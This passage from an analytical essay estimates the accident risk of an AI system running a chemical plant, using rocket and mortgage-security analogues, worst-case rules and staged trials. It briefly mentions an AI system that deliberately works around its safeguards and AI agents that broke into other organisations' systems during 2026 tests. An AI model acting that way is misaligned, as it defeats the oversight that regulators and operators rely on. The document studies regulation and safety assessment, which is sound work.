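The time-pressure entry for mortgage securities is based on MacKenzie's finding that buyers who once had a week to analyse a security often had less than a day by 2005 or 2006. On this comparison, a developer who is short of time and has many identical copies of a goal-directed system should use mortgage securities as the analogy. A developer with a fixed program in a single plant has better reason to use rockets.

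However, the same causes can produce errors of different sizes in two technologies. Errors with mortgage securities were unusually large because the securities were layered, so a moderate rise in mortgage defaults could ruin thousands of them that had looked almost riskless. A plant controller may have no threshold at which a moderate change does so much damage.

The rule also leaves a developer free to choose which causes matter. With four analogues and four columns, the developer can justify almost any ranking by emphasising the columns that suit it, and will probably describe its own schedule as mild.

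### Putting the records in the same units

The rocket multipliers describe programmes over their early flights, whether or not anything went wrong on a particular flight. The mortgage multiplier describes securities issued just before a crisis. To make them more comparable, the assessor can average the mortgage multiplier over quiet years as well. If a crisis like that comes one year in 25 and the ratings are accurate the rest of the time, the average multiplier is

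$$\frac{24 \times 1 + 1 \times 230}{25} \approx 10.$$

This is the same as the multiplier for Soyuz, and it reduces the arithmetic mean for the plant from 6.2% to about 0.7%. No other adjustment in this example makes as much difference. But nobody knows how often such a crisis happens. The average multiplier is 24 if it happens one year in 10 and about 3 if it happens one year in 100, so a developer can get a convenient figure by choosing the frequency.

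Very large multipliers also have to be converted before they can be applied to a probability. Fideres' *structured credit ratings*, a consultancy's analysis, puts the default rate for AAA-rated mortgage CDOs issued in 2006 at 50%, which is 5,000 times S&P's prediction of below 0.01%. Multiplying the plant's 1 in 1,000 by 5,000 gives an impossible probability of 5. The same default rates differ by a factor of about 10,000 when expressed as odds, and multiplying the plant's odds by that factor gives a probability of about 91%. For the AA− securities, the same conversion only lowers the result from 23% to about 21%.

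### Predicting each analogue from the others

An assessor can also test each multiplier by using it to predict the other three. Delta's multiplier of 2 is too low by factors of 2.5, 5 and 115, so its typical error (the geometric mean) is a factor of about 11. The typical error is about 6 for both the Shuttle and Soyuz multipliers, and about 50 for the mortgage multiplier. The test therefore favours a multiplier of 5 or 10.

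But any test of this kind favours analogues near the middle of the list. It rejects the mortgage securities because three of the four analogues are rockets. If three were financial instead, it would probably reject the Shuttle. A developer that wants a low multiplier can therefore add a few mild cases to the list.

The test is more useful for showing how little the list can predict. If the logarithms of the four multipliers are a random sample from a normal distribution, a 90% prediction interval for a fifth multiplier runs from about 0.05 to 2,800. An assessor with only the rockets would have got a much narrower interval and had no warning of the mortgage securities.

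### Choosing before seeing the result

The company can choose one or more of the four analogues in 15 ways. If it can also choose between an arithmetic and a geometric mean whenever it uses more than one, it has 26 possible calculations. Six of them would allow the plant to open. A company that tries several and publishes only one can therefore get the answer it wants without making an arithmetic error.

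The usual remedy is to fix the analogues, the weights and the updating rule in advance. This works well when the results are unknown, but the NASA ratios and the default rates of mortgage securities are already public, so a developer can work out the answer before choosing the method. For the remedy to work here, someone other than the developer must choose the method, or a regulator must apply one method to many developers so that it can't tailor the method to any of them.

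A fixed method can also lock in an error. If a company registers Delta's multiplier and tests a year later show that the system deliberately works around its safeguards, the company should not have to keep that multiplier. It would be safer to let new evidence raise the allowance immediately but require independent agreement before lowering it.

### Taking the worst credible case

Using the highest credible multiplier prevents a developer from offsetting an analogue that has a high multiplier with several that have low ones. With a multiplier of 230, the plant passes only if the engineers reduce the known risk to about 1 in 46,000 a year.

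The allowance then depends on which analogues count as "credible". If Fideres' figure of 5,000 counts, the known risk would have to be 1 in a million. Adding analogues can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the allowance grows as people search harder for disasters. Setting the allowance too low is at least as likely in practice, because a developer can remove the whole increase by arguing that mortgage securities have nothing to do with chemical plants.

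The rule also ignores how common each multiplier is, so it gives the same answer whether one analogue in four or one in 4,000 had a multiplier of 230. It therefore works better as a check on an average than as a replacement for one. If the average and the worst case lead to the same decision, the company needn't settle which analogue is right. If they lead to different decisions, the company knows which analogue it needs to investigate.

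### Limiting exposure until a record exists

A sceptic could conclude from this that no number is warranted. The regulator could instead let the AI system run one plant for a month with staff ready to take over, then a few plants, then more, until the system has a record of its own. This is attractive because a wrong guess about the risk does much less damage when the system runs only one plant.

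The obvious reply is that someone still has to choose the month. Suppose the regulator will accept a 1 in 200 chance of an accident during the trial. A month is short enough only if the annual risk is about 6% or less. More generally, a trial that lasts $t$ years and has a tolerated accident chance of $a$ implies an annual risk of at most about

$$p = \frac{a}{t}.$$

With the multiplier of 10, the trial could last six months. With the multiplier of 230, it could last only eight days.

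This reply is right that the length of the trial implies a multiplier, but that multiplier is an upper limit, which is easier to defend than an estimate. A regulator that allows a month-long trial doesn't have to choose among multipliers of 2, 5 and 10, because all three would permit a longer one. It only has to reject the mortgage multiplier or give it a low enough weight.

The reply fails if the trial limits the size of the harm. An AI system that runs a plant filled with water could have an accident every day without poisoning anyone, so the regulator wouldn't need to know how often accidents happen, only to be confident that the limit will hold. That is uncertain for a system connected to the internet, since the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests. The regulator would then need to estimate how often containment fails, and would again have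 to look for an analogue.

Expanding the trial is harder to justify without a risk estimate borrowed from another technology. After $n$ accident-free plant-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of $3/n$ on the annual risk. If the regulator wants to keep the chance of an accident in the next stage below 1 in 200 even if the true risk equals that bound, the next stage can add only $n/600$ plant-years. At that pace, total exposure would take about 1,400 stages to grow tenfold. Any practical schedule therefore depends on the true risk being well below the bound, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the trial's own record.

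Staged exposure and borrowed figures are more useful together. Ten plant-years without an accident are almost enough to rule out the mortgage multiplier, which had dominated the arithmetic mean. They do little to distinguish between the Delta and Soyuz rocket multipliers, because ten plant-years would pass without an accident 98% of the time if Delta's multiplier were right and 90% of the time if Soyuz's were. A regulator could therefore use the analogues to set the length of the first trial, use the trial to test the most extreme analogue, and keep relying on the others for much longer.

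If the developer replaces the model, the regulator has to decide how many of the earlier plant-years still count, which is another choice of reference class.
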